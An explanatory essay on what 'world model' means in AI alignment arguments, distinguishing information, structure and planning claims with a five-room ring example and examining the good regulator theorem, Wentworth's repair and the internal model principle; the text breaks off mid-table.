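# Which kind of world model do AI alignment arguments need?

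## Three claims made with the words "world model"

A world model is a representation inside a system from which one could work out the state of the system's environment, or what would happen if the system acted. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the human mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. Control engineers have long used explicit models to predict the results of actions, and so have researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards. Whether intelligent behaviour needs such a model has long been disputed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that a machine can do without an internal copy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue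 in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals needs a world model.

The dispute matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, because several alignment arguments assume that a capable system has a world model. People do not always mean the same thing by this. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the meaning of the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators, and models that predict observations and actions together. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes two partly overlapping uses, one for models meant for understanding and one for models meant for prediction. A distinction among three claims matters more for the alignment arguments. The first is that a system carries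 information about its environment, the second that it contains a structured model with parts one could change, and the third that it plans with such a model. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one can be very poor evidence for another.

### A ring of five rooms

A small example helps distinguish the three claims. Five rooms, numbered 1 to 5, are arranged in order in a ring, with a door between each pair of neighboring rooms. An agent, which here means anything that observes and acts, receives a room number and must take the shortest route there.

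A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment. In the ring, it is the room the agent is in. An *action* is a move available to the agent, here going through one of two doors. The *transition function*, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. In the ring, every probability is 0 or 1, so the function consists of ten facts, one for each of the two doors in each of the five rooms. A *policy* maps what an agent has observed, and its goal if it has been given one, to an action. In general, a policy may need the whole history of observations, but if the agent can see which room it is in, the policy needs only the room and the goal.

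*Regret* is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible on the same task. An agent that always leaves by the door towards the next higher number (and from 5 to 1) eventually reaches every room, but it averages 2.5 moves a trip where the best policy averages 1.5, so its regret is one move. Richens and colleagues use a relative version, the failure rate δ, which requires the agent to achieve each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability that any policy could manage. This one-way agent has a failure rate of zero if the goal is only to arrive, but it fails on half of all trips if the goal is to arrive by the shortest way. How well an agent does, and what it has to know, therefore depend on the task.

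One more quantity comes from information theory. *Mutual information* measures how much one learns about X from observing Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X), the entropy of X, is the uncertainty about X before seeing Y, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of the five rooms, the uncertainty about its position is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and a memory cell that always holds the right room number removes all of it. If X and Y are independent, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information doesn't account for how hard it is to decode X from Y, or whether anything in the system ever does so.

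### The information claim

The *information claim* is that one could predict or recover facts about the environment from the system's states or policy. This information is of two kinds, and a system often has one without the other. State information is about the environment's present state, such as which room the agent is in. Dynamics information is about how the environment behaves (its transition function), such as which room lies behind which door.

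The first agent in the example contains only a table. It reads the number on the wall, looks up its destination in the table and goes to that room.

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | **2** | **2** | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | **1** | – | 3 | 3 | **1** |
| 3 | **2** | 2 | – | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | – | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | **1** | 4 | 4 | – |

(The bold entries matter later, when a door closes.) Anyone who has the table can draw the map, even though it lists only twenty first moves and no doors. If the first move of a trip leads straight to the destination, the two rooms are adjacent. This is true of ten of the twenty entries, which give each of the five doors twice. Readers could still recover the map, with a little more work, if the maker had written only "left" or "right" in each entry. From room 1, the entries for rooms 2 and 3 would both be "right". Room 2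 must be nearer, because the way from 2 to 3 is also "right", while the way from 3 to 2 is "left".

Suppose an observer knows that five numbered rooms form a ring but not in what order. Twelve rings are possible, so if all are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, and the table removes all of it. This calculation depends on the set of twelve possible rings. One can check directly how well an agent's internal state tracks its position, because the position changes from minute to minute. But the doors of a single building do not change, so they leave no uncertainty for a record to reduce. A claim that a system carries information about dynamics therefore assumes a range of possible environments, whether or not that range is stated. Richens and colleagues supply such a range, because their procedure for recovering a transition function takes only the agent's policy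 as input and works for every environment that meets their assumptions.

In most real environments, actions have uncertain outcomes, and each choice a policy makes then reveals a comparison between probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives the example of a chain of five states in which moving left succeeds with probability p_L and moving right with probability p_R. A failed move leaves the agent where it was, and from either end, one more successful step outward returns it to the middle. Suppose the agent starts in the middle, and its goal is to reach one of the ends and be back in the middle at the very next step. It succeeds with probability p_L if it always goes left and p_R if it always goes right. An optimal agent's choice therefore shows which probability is larger, but not by how much, and a nearly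 optimal agent's choice shows this only approximately. Estimating the probabilities themselves requires many such choices, over more elaborate goals.

The two most careful definitions available lead to opposite answers about whether the table agent has a world model. Richens and colleagues count any approximation of the transition function with bounded error as a world model, and they distinguish this from a representation of the present state alone. By that standard, the table agent's policy encodes a perfect world model. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions and ask whether a network represents the present state of the world. They also deny that accurate behaviour is enough. A program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The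 two definitions don't contradict each other, because the first concerns what a policy determines and the second concerns how a network computes. But it is a mistake to use a result proved under the first definition in an argument that needs the second.

### The structure claim

The *structure claim* is that parts of the system stand for parts of the environment, so that changing one of these internal parts changes the system's predictions or behaviour as the matching change in the environment would.

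The second agent keeps an estimate of its position. When it enters a room, it copies the number on the wall into a memory cell, then consults the cell instead of the wall. It still acts by habit, looking up the stored number in the same table of first moves. Suppose it is in room 1 with orders to go to room 2, and someone overwrites the 1 in its memory with a 4. It now looks for a door to room 3, which would be the correct move if it were in room 4. The cell represents the agent's position in the full sense of the structure claim.

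Li and colleagues describe a similar agent, a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network tracks the robot's place on a simplified floor plan and uses that to determine its movements. They require the function that reads the model out of the network to come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, because otherwise that function may be doing the computing. They also count the model as causal only if it accounts for some varying aspect of the output, since a network could hold a perfect model in one half of its activations and compute its output entirely from the other half. If the table agent had a floor plan that it never consulted, the plan would carry 3.58 bits about the building, but editing it would not change what the agent does. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction in robotics, where a model's three-dimensional form is not evidence that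 the model is accurate or that the agent uses it.

Closing the door between rooms 1 and 2 turns the ring into a corridor and makes the six bold entries in the table wrong. Four of them (from 1 to 2 and to 3, from 2 to 1 and to 5) send the agent straight at the closed door. The other two (from 3 to 1, from 5 to 2) send it to a room where its next move is toward the closed door. The remaining fourteen entries are still right. The second agent does no better, since it uses the same table and its memory cell represents its position but not the doors.

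The six entries do not divide up by door, because the trip from 1 to 3 depends on both the door between 1 and 2 and the one between 2 and 3. One could still say that the six together are the part that stands for the door, and that changing them all is a good edit, since parts need not be compact and in a neural network may well not be. The bigger problem is that whoever makes the correction needs a map to work out which six entries to change, so much of the structure is in the editor. Richens and colleagues raise a similar worry about methods that learn, with human supervision, to read a model out of a network's activations, where it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the reading device, or in both jointly. How simple an edit must be before we credit the system with the structure is a matter of degree, so the structure claim is vague too.

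The claim that a system has a structured model must also specify what the model is of, because a system can have a structured model of the state without having one of the dynamics. The second agent, for example, has a structured model of its position but not of the building.

### The planning claim

The *planning claim* is that the system chooses actions by running a structured model on candidate actions and comparing the predicted results.

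The third agent holds a list of the five doors. Given a destination, it takes each of the two doors open to it, follows the list onwards from there, counts the moves to the goal and goes the way that needs fewer. When the door between 1 and 2 closes, someone has to strike one item off the list. All six affected choices then come out right and the other fourteen stay as they were, including on trips that the agent has never made. (Had the agent stored the ten transitions one by one, it would need two changes, one for each side of the door.)

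*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the model inside such an agent, which is descriptive because it approximates what would follow from an action, from the planner, which is normative because it picks the action that best serves an objective. One can replace either and keep the other, so the same list of doors would also serve an agent whose objective was the longest route. A failure can come from the model, if the list is wrong, or from the planner, if the objective or search is wrong, and treating the two as one thing hides which. Some models, such as forecasting simulators and video generators, have no planner attached.

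As long as all the doors stay open, the three agents behave identically on all twenty trips. No record of their undisturbed behaviour, however long, would show which one searches. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem has a similar limit. It establishes that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not whether the agent uses that model for planning or anything else.

### Which claims imply which

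Planning implies structure by definition, because an agent can run a model on a candidate action only if it has parts that respond to the action roughly as the world would. Structure doesn't imply planning, since the second agent has structure but doesn't plan. The table agent has information but neither structure nor planning, so information doesn't imply either of them.

An agent can plan without being well informed. Suppose a fourth agent searches as the third does, but uses a list of doors that its maker copied from another building, where the rooms run 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and back to 1. None of the listed doors exists in the ring. When sent from room 1 to room 3, the agent looks for a door to 3 and finds a wall. It still has structure, because it has a part for each supposed door, and deleting a door from the list changes its plans as it should in the building the list describes. It also plans,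 because it compares candidate actions before each move. But the list would have been the same in any of the twelve rings, so it carries no information about the doors of this one.

The reason for the error matters. Suppose the maker had instead surveyed the ring correctly and then, by some consistent blunder, listed exactly those pairs of rooms that have no door between them. The list would be the same as before, and just as useless to the agent. But an observer who knew of the blunder could recover the true map from it, and the mutual information would be the full 3.58 bits. A claim about information should therefore come with some measure of error, because an observer can recover the truth from a system that has it wrong. Richens and colleagues bound the difference between the recovered transition probabilities and the true ones. They also consider agents that are nearly optimal according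 to their own model rather than in the world, and for these their procedure returns the agent's own model, whether or not it is true. In the five-room example, reading off the doors as before from the first moves that the fourth agent tries to make gives the other building's plan.

State information and dynamics information are independent too. If the second agent had no table and followed the one-way rule from earlier, stopping when its memory cell showed the destination, it would track its position perfectly (2.32 bits), but its rule would work unchanged in any ring whose doors had the same left and right markings. Conversely, a copy of the first agent's table, kept apart from the agent, specifies where every door is but not where the agent is.

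At least in this building, an agent's success guarantees that its policy contains information about the dynamics. If an agent makes all twenty trips by the shortest route, one can recover the map from its policy, whether or not it searches. The third agent's map is right because the agent relies on it and succeeds at every trip. Planning alone would not guarantee that the map is right.

### The deflationary reading, and four arguments to test

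On the *deflationary reading*, "it has a world model" is just a useful way for an observer to describe a system, and there is no further fact about what the system represents. Someone who holds this view on philosophical grounds can accept all the arithmetic above and still deny that it settles what any of the agents really represents.

Four alignment arguments rely on the premise. If training selects systems for success over a wide enough class of tasks, a selection theorem could establish, before anyone looks inside those systems, that they must have a certain internal property, such as a world model. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) argues that if a system contains both a general-purpose search and a concept of what its users intend, people with good enough tools for reading its internals could align it by pointing the search at the concept. According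 to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to learn how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, so that the AI will honestly answer straightforward questions to which it knows the answer. *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values concern variables in a person's own world model. If a system's goals likewise concern variables in its own world model, people must find that model before they can read the goals.

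## The good regulator theorem and its repair

The best-known argument that success requires a model is older than AI alignment. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that whatever controls a system well must be a model of that system. They call the controller a *regulator*, a system that acts to keep some outcome steady or within a chosen set. Their examples include an airport control tower and the brain. They thought the theorem meant there "can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment". The Santa Fe Institute's press has since included the paper in a collection of foundational papers in complexity science, where Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, connects it with later work in information theory and nonlinear dynamics.

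Conant and Ashby proved a much weaker claim than the title of their paper. If the title were true, one could infer a world model from good performance alone, and the argument from selection theorems depends on that inference.

### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem, S is the state of the system to be controlled, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome. S and R determine Z, so Z = ψ(R, S) for some function ψ. When a hunter fires at a pheasant, for example, S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R covers events in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. The probabilities of the states are given, and a regulator is a conditional distribution p(R | S), the probability of each action in each state.

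Conant and Ashby considered three standards for a good regulator. The outcome might always fall in a set of good outcomes, or its deviations might be small on some numerical scale, or its entropy might be low. They chose entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

In the theorem, a good regulator is one that minimizes H(Z), which makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

The proof relies on the concavity of entropy. If one mixes two different distributions over outcomes, the mixture has more entropy than the two have on average. Suppose that in some state s a regulator sometimes does r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Label them so that z₁ is at least as probable as z₂ overall. Now shift a little probability, Δ, from r₂ to r₁ in state s. Outcome z₁ gains Δ, z₂ loses it, and the entropy changes at the rate

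dH/dΔ = log [(p(z₂) − Δ) / (p(z₁) + Δ)]

This is negative for any Δ above zero, so the entropy falls and the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It may still alternate between actions that lead to the same outcome, but keeping any one of these actions and dropping the others does not change H(Z). Doing this in every state gives an optimal regulator whose action is a deterministic function of the state, R = h(S).

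That is the whole theorem. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping h". They admit that other regulators may do equally well without being models in this sense, but call them unnecessarily complex. But the only complexity the proof removes is randomness that doesn't improve regulation.

### Two water tanks

How significant this is depends on ψ, as two small examples show. In each, a tank collects rain and has a tap that can top it up. Half of all days are dry and half are wet, and each day the regulator opens the tap or leaves it closed. The first tank has an overflow pipe, so the water never rises above full. The second has no overflow pipe and floods if the tap is open on a wet day. There are four possible deterministic rules, and the outcomes of each are listed for a dry day first and then a wet day.

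| Rule | With overflow | H(Z) | Without overflow | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | full, full | 0 bits | full, flooded | 1 bit |
| Always closed | low, full | 1 bit | low, full | 1 bit |
| Open if dry, closed if wet | full, full | 0 bits | full, full | 0 bits |
| Closed if dry, open if wet | low, full | 1 bit | low, flooded | 1 bit |

For the tank with an overflow, a tap that has rusted open is an optimal regulator. Its position carries no information about the weather, so I(R; S) = 0. But a constant is still a function of the weather, so the rusted tap satisfies the theorem and counts as a model of the weather. A tap that opens on dry days and closes on wet ones carries one bit about the weather but regulates the tank no better or worse. The theorem doesn't favour either tap, since both are deterministic.

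In the tank without an overflow, the only rule that achieves zero entropy is to open the tap on dry days and keep it closed on wet ones. I(R; S) is then one bit, the maximum possible information about whether the day is dry or wet. A regulator that followed this rule except for leaving the tap closed on 20% of dry days would leave the tank full on 90% of days and low on 10%, for an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

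Even in this case, the tap needs to reflect only the differences in the weather that change its best position. Suppose half of the wet days bring drizzle and half bring storms, and the right response to both is a closed tap. The uncertainty about the weather is now 1.5 bits, but the tap's position still carries only one bit. So good regulation in Conant and Ashby's sense implies a correlation between action and state only where the best action differs from state to state.

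### What the critics objected to

A comment on Wentworth (2021), *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, quotes the mathematician John Baez on the original good regulator paper. Baez got stuck because the paper uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion, so he guessed at the core of the theorem and proved that. Wentworth writes that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

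Wentworth's main complaint is about the word "model". People who make a model usually reconstruct a system's variables or structure from partial information. Conant and Ashby begin with a regulator that has only partial information, but their proof is about one that chooses p(R | S), and so has direct access to the state. A regulator that simply copied its input to its output would qualify as a model, although, as he points out, it would have reconstructed nothing.

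The commenter who quoted Baez also objected to using entropy as the measure of a good regulator. In a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish, a regulator that fights the rubbish will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, while one that does nothing will always get the same result. Doing nothing therefore gives the outcome lower entropy, so the idle regulator is the "good" one. Wentworth replied that minimising entropy is less restrictive than it looks, because one can often construct a variable whose entropy falls as utility rises, though he conceded that the original proof does not cover his construction. I(R; S) can be zero on either standard, since the rusted tap is also the best regulator for someone who wants a full tank.

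### Regulators that see only part of the state

Wentworth makes the theorem less trivial by giving the regulator an observation X in place of the state S, and by judging it on expected utility. On observing x, the regulator should choose the action r that maximises

Σₛ Σ_z u(z) P(z | r, s) P(s | x)

The observation enters this expression only through P(s | x), the *posterior distribution*, which gives the probability of each state given what the regulator has observed. If two observations lead to the same posterior, they pose the same problem, and a regulator with no needless variation will respond to them in the same way. It therefore behaves as if it worked out the posterior, forgot the observation and decided from the posterior alone. A fixed table from observations to actions could produce the same behaviour, so the regulator need not actually do any of these things.

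Wentworth was not sure whether the result also holds when the aim is to minimise entropy. One can maximise expected utility by finding the best action for each observation separately, but this method does not work for minimising entropy. In the tank without an overflow, closing the tap on dry days and opening it on wet ones makes the outcome certain on each kind of day, but across all days the tank is as likely to be low as flooded.

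*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) shows that the result does hold. Suppose that on one observation the regulator takes action r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise, and that its behaviour on every other observation is fixed. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a weighted average of the distribution that would result if it always took r₁ on that observation, with weight q, and the one that would result if it always took r₂, with weight 1 − q. If these two distributions differ, at least one has less entropy than the average, because entropy is strictly concave, so randomising cannot be optimal. If they are the same, randomising is unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to two observations with the same posterior, because a regulator that treats them differently is in effect randomising between two actions in one situation. Harwood's version also allows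 chance to affect the outcome and drops Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that all optimal regulators lead to the same distribution of outcomes.

Harwood says explicitly that all of these results, including his own, are about behaviour. They relate a regulator's inputs to its outputs, and the only constraint they place on its internal workings is that these can produce that behaviour.

### The thermostat

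A commenter on Harwood's post, arguing from control theory, asked for a single practical example to which the theorem applies. A room thermostat holds the temperature the user sets by measuring the outcome and correcting it over time, without modelling or learning anything. In the theorem's setup there is no time, the regulator can't see Z, and Z has no effect on S. The commenter concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats or to anything else in control theory. He also noted that holding a room precisely at the wrong temperature gives an outcome with as little entropy as holding it at the right one.

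Harwood largely agreed. He described the setup as a toy model that is of interest for the theory of agents but probably of no use for building a thermostat. For controllers that act continuously, he pointed to the internal model principle, a different theorem with its own assumptions.

Conant and Ashby, however, had claimed to cover this case. They distinguish regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause. A cow regulates her temperature in both ways. A centre in her brain makes her muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after her blood has cooled. Usually her skin detects cold air, and her body responds before her blood cools. Conant and Ashby consider control by error primitive, since some error must always remain for it to work on, but they say the theorem applies to it equally well.

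A thermostat switches the heating on or off as a function of the temperature, which is all that Conant and Ashby require of a model. This is presumably why Wentworth calls the theorem trivial for feedback control. The thermostat is consistent with what they proved, but it is a counterexample to their title if "model" has its ordinary meaning.

### Remembering before the task is known

None of the versions so far gives a regulator a reason to have an internal model. Wentworth's main repair supplies one by changing when the information arrives. The regulator first receives data, X, and must store whatever it will need in a memory, M, before it learns its task, Y. It must then choose its action, R, using only M and Y. The outcome depends on the action, the state and the task. Wentworth also assumes that M holds the least information that still allows the best possible performance.

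A farmer has hay worth 100 and will lose all of it if it rains while the hay is uncovered. In the evening the farmer receives one of four equally likely forecasts and writes a note. In the morning the farmer has only the note, and learns whether covering the hay that day will cost 50 or 20. Covering is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss.

| Forecast | Chance of rain | Cover for 50? | Cover for 20? | Smallest sufficient note |
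|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | no | no | 1 |
| B | 30% | no | yes | 2 |
| C | 30% | no | yes | 2 |
| D | 80% | yes | yes | 3 |

If the cost were always 50, the note would only have to distinguish D from the other forecasts, which takes about 0.81 bits on average. If the cost may also be 20, the note must also distinguish A from B and C, which raises the average to 1.5 bits. Copying the whole forecast would take 2 bits. The extra half bit would record whether the forecast was B or C (they might come from different weather stations), which doesn't matter at any covering cost.

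The general proof has the same two halves. Call the regulator's plan for every possible task its strategy. Two observations with the same posterior call for the same strategy, so a memory that holds no more than it must will not distinguish them. For the other half, Wentworth requires a rich enough set of tasks. Whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, there must be at least one task for which the best actions differ. A memory that confused the two observations would then lead to a mistake on that task, so an optimal regulator has to keep them apart. Together these give

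M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the optimal strategy is unique. The memory keeps everything in the data that bears on the state, and nothing else.

The conclusion depends on each assumption. A regulator that does not keep its memory small must still distinguish different posteriors, but it may store much more as well. If the task arrives together with the data, the regulator needs no memory, and the farmer can act from a table of forecasts and costs. If the set of tasks is narrow, the regulator needs to keep only the distinctions that those tasks depend on. If the regulator is good but not optimal, the proof does not apply, because the regulator might make its few mistakes on exactly the tasks that would have forced it to remember.

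The condition about tasks has a precedent in economics. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for all utility functions. This is true exactly when one could produce the second source by processing the first, perhaps with added noise. Whitmeyer (2024) describes the resulting order as a way to compare sources by the welfare they give to someone who maximises expected utility. paulom (2023), in *Natural Abstraction*, derives Wentworth's theorem from an extension of Blackwell's. If a memory has to serve every task, it must therefore be possible to make any other useful memory from it.

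A regulator with a single fixed purpose does not face such pressure. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that a regulator needs to model only what is relevant to utility, and that in many settings good estimates of each state's value would be enough, without a model of the environment. In his reply, Wentworth agrees fully about the original theorem and "at least somewhat" about his own.

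### What the memory contains

Wentworth writes that the memory has to store exactly the posterior, up to a choice of encoding. paulom objects that this overstates what the memory must contain, and the farmer's note shows why. Suppose the forecasts had meant 15%, 40%, 40% and 90%. The farmer would write the same three marks and make the same decisions at both costs. The note sorts the forecasts correctly, but neither the note nor the farmer's way of reading it determines whether a 2 means 30% or 40%. If covering might also cost 35, the farmer should cover at that cost if a 2 means 40%, but not if it means 30%. The farmer would then respond to a 2 differently in the two cases, but the note would be the same. On paulom's account, an agent that can act optimally for any utility function does have to model the posterior, but the model belongs to the memory and the policy together.

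I think this correction matters for anyone hoping to find a model by looking at the memory. The theorem's equation still holds, because it is about which observations the memory distinguishes. But the theorem no longer gives us reason to think we could read the probabilities off the memory without knowing how the rest of the system uses it.

Readers of Wentworth's post soon applied the theorem to neural networks, treating the training data as X, the network's weights as the memory, and new inputs after training as what determines the task. A network trained on varied problems would then need to store information about the world in its weights. One commenter noted that real training data may never make every difference between posteriors matter, and suggested that the network will store information about the aspects of the world that have affected its performance so far. Wentworth thought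 this basically correct, but said that fitting each architecture to the theorem's causal assumptions would take careful work. The commenter's suggestion is a reasonable expectation about trained networks, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because training guarantees neither optimal performance nor the smallest possible memory.

For the information claim, Conant and Ashby's theorem supports at most a correlation between a regulator's actions and the system's state, and the rusted tap shows that this correlation can be zero. Wentworth's repair supports much more, because the regulator must hold the information ahead of time and in a form that serves many tasks. Whether this information is about the present state or about dynamics depends on what S includes. For the farmer, S is the weather. For an agent that explores a building before it learns where it must go, S could include the layout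 of the doors.

Neither theorem supports the planning claim. The farmer can look up what to do in a table with a row for each of the three marks and a column for each of the two costs, without ever comparing the consequences of covering the hay with those of leaving it uncovered.

The structure claim is harder to judge. If someone replaces a 1 on the farmer's note with a 3, the farmer will cover the hay at either cost, just as if forecast D had arrived. In Wentworth's setup, the data can affect the action only through the memory, so replacing the memory's whole contents always has the same effect as receiving the corresponding data. But the setup takes the memory's existence and location as given, and the theorem does not divide the memory into parts. Suppose the note has to cover both rain and wind, with three possible forecasts for each. Nine marks are enough, one for each combination,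 and the farmer may assign them in any order. Someone who wanted to change only what the note records about rain would need the farmer's key to the marks, and the theorem does not require that key to be simple.

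## The internal model principle in control theory

The control theorists Francis and Wonham proved the internal model principle, which Harwood pointed to, for linear systems in 1976. It concerns controllers that hold some quantity exactly at its target despite a disturbance that never dies away. According to the original statement, quoted in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022), such a controller must use feedback and contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals". Exogenous signals are disturbances and changes of target that come from outside, and "reduplicated" means that a controller of several quantities needs a copy of the model for each.

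### Cooling a room

Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, u the heat that a controller adds (or removes, if u is negative), and d the heat from an oven that someone has left on. Suppose the temperature changes at the rate

dx/dt = −x + u + d

With d = 1 and no control, the room settles one degree too warm. A proportional controller sets u = −kx, where x is the error and k is the gain, and the room settles at x = 1/(1 + k). A gain of 9 leaves an error of 0.1, and a gain of 99 leaves 0.01. No finite gain removes the error, because at x = 0 the controller would stop cooling and the oven would warm the room again.

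An integrator does remove it. The controller keeps a running total, w, of past errors and adds it to its output:

dw/dt = −16x, u = −9x + w

The total stops changing only when x = 0, and the room stays at x = 0 only if w = −d. The integrator's output therefore settles at −1, which exactly cancels the oven. (Any positive number would do in place of 16, but with this one the room settles without oscillating.)

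This controller does poorly if the oven's heat rises and falls as sin 4t. The temperature then keeps swinging by 0.1 degrees either side of the target, slightly more than the 0.093 that proportional control alone would leave. To remove the swing, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency:

dw₁/dt = 4w₂ − 16x, dw₂/dt = −4w₁, u = −9x + w₁

When x = 0, w₁ keeps oscillating at frequency 4 without any input. Until then, the errors adjust the amplitude and phase of the oscillation, and they vanish once w₁ = −sin 4t.

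The controller must contain something like this because it receives only zeros while the error stays at zero, yet it must keep producing the signal that cancels the disturbance. It must therefore be able to generate that signal by itself. Bin and colleagues derive the same condition for nonlinear systems.

### What the controller copies

The controller copies the rule that generates the disturbance. The designer has to build in the right frequency, but not the size or timing of the swing, because the controller sets both from the errors. If the oven's heat starts to swing at frequency 5, the oscillator above leaves a temperature swing of about 0.09 degrees however long it runs.

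The controller also doesn't have to copy disturbances that fade, because the room recovers from those anyway. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017), which covers systems with many inputs and outputs, requires the controller to contain only the signal generator's unstable dynamics, those whose signals persist or grow. This requirement holds even without disturbances if the target follows such a signal.

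The controller does not copy the plant, which is the control engineer's word for the thing under control (here the room). If the cooling unit is 10% stronger than its maker specified, the integrator still brings the error to zero, and w settles at about −0.91 instead of −1. Francis and Wonham's theorem is about controllers that are robust in this sense, meaning that they still regulate the plant after it changes slightly. A unit that measured nothing and always cooled by 1 would also hold the original room exactly at its target, but it would not be robust. If the unit were 10% stronger, the same setting would leave the room 0.1 degrees too cold. Even so, its constant output might count as a model of a constant disturbance, and González and Antsaklis (1989), in *Internal Models in Regulation, Stabilization, and Tracking*, call it a mistake to think that internal models are absent when regulation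 isn't robust.

In nonlinear systems, the plant affects what the controller has to contain. Suppose the oven warms the room in proportion to d² rather than d. If d = sin 4t, the controller has to produce −sin² 4t, which equals −½ + ½ cos 8t. The controller therefore needs an integrator and an oscillator of frequency 8, but nothing in it has to oscillate at frequency 4. So the controller contains a model of the signal it must produce, and how closely this model resembles the source of the disturbance depends on the plant. The controller need not contain anything about ovens or the rest of the building.

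### The abstract version

Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, extended the result to systems described only by sets and functions, with no linear equations. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states the principle compactly.

Suppose a town's demand for water cycles through low, medium and high, changing once a shift, and a pump has three settings to match. If the setting is right, the reservoir stays at its proper level and the pump receives no error signal, but it still moves to the next setting when the shift ends. If the setting is wrong, the change in the reservoir's level indicates the demand, and the pump starts the next shift at the right setting.

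Let x be the state of the whole system, which here consists of the demand and the setting. Let α(x) be the state that follows x, and let γ(x) be the controller's part of x. Let K be the set of good states, in which the setting matches the demand.

The theorem needs three main assumptions. The first is perfect regulation, which means that from any starting point the system ends up in a set A of good states and never leaves it. In the town, A contains the three matched pairs of demand and setting. The second is detectability, which means that any two different states x in A produce different sequences of controller states γ(x), γ(α(x)), γ(α(α(x))), .... The third is the feedback condition, which means that while the system is in a good state, the controller is autonomous: its next state depends only on its present one. Formally, if x and y are both in A and γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).

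The conclusion is that γ is one-to-one on A, and that the controller has a rule of its own, α_C, with

α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x))

Letting the whole system take a step and then looking at the controller gives the same result as looking at the controller first and letting it take a step by its own rule. In the town, each setting corresponds to exactly one level of demand, and the settings follow one another in the same order as the levels.

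To prove this, suppose two states in A have the same controller state. By the feedback condition, their successors also have the same controller state. The successors are in A too, so the same holds at every later step. The two states therefore produce identical sequences in the controller, and by detectability they must be the same state.

### What each assumption contributes

Under the feedback condition, the controller's next state depends only on its present one, which is equivalent to the existence of the rule α_C. Detectability then makes the map one-to-one. Perfect regulation contributes least, because it only ensures that the feedback condition applies at every step. The proof does not use whatever makes the good states good.

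A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle*, a post that explains the abstract theorem, complained that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The post's author largely agreed, but read Wonham as adding the claim that real controllers naturally meet the theorem's assumptions when they work as intended. Whether the theorem applies to real controllers therefore depends largely on whether that claim is true.

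One can always make detectability hold by relabelling the states. Suppose the town also flies a flag on alternate shifts. The pump's settings never reflect the flag, so detectability fails if the flag is part of the state. As the post explains, one can then merge any states that never make a difference to the controller, which in the town leaves only the demand. But merging can also leave a trivial model. If any setting would keep the reservoir at its proper level, a pump stuck at one setting would regulate perfectly, and all the states would merge into one. The pump would then be a one-state model of a one-state world, much like the rusted tap.

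The theorem as stated so far matches the controller's states with states of the whole system, which includes the controller. To reach a conclusion about the environment alone, Wonham also assumes that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one settled state of the whole system. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) find this assumption strong and hard to motivate in practice. Without it, they show only that the controller models the whole system, in the weaker sense that its states are a simplified version of the system's states and change consistently with them.

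The feedback condition is the most restrictive in practice. Baltieri and colleagues point out that it fails for an ordinary controller that faces noise and has some margin for error. Such a controller has to react to the noise while it is still inside the margin, so it is never autonomous. Wonham also derives the condition from robustness, by requiring regulation to stay perfect while the parameters of the environment and plant vary. They must vary so widely that, for a fixed state of the controller, the environment and plant pass through all their possible states. The controller's next state is the same throughout, so it cannot depend on them. This version of the theorem is less circular, but it still requires perfect regulation.

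### Comparison with the good regulator theorem

The internal model principle uses "model" in a stronger sense than Conant and Ashby did, because it concerns change over time. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* contrasts it with the good regulator theorem and its extensions, in which a regulator responds to the environment's state without modeling how that state changes. In the abstract internal model principle, a controller models how the environment changes but does not respond to it, at least while regulation is perfect.

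| | Good regulator theorem | Internal model principle |
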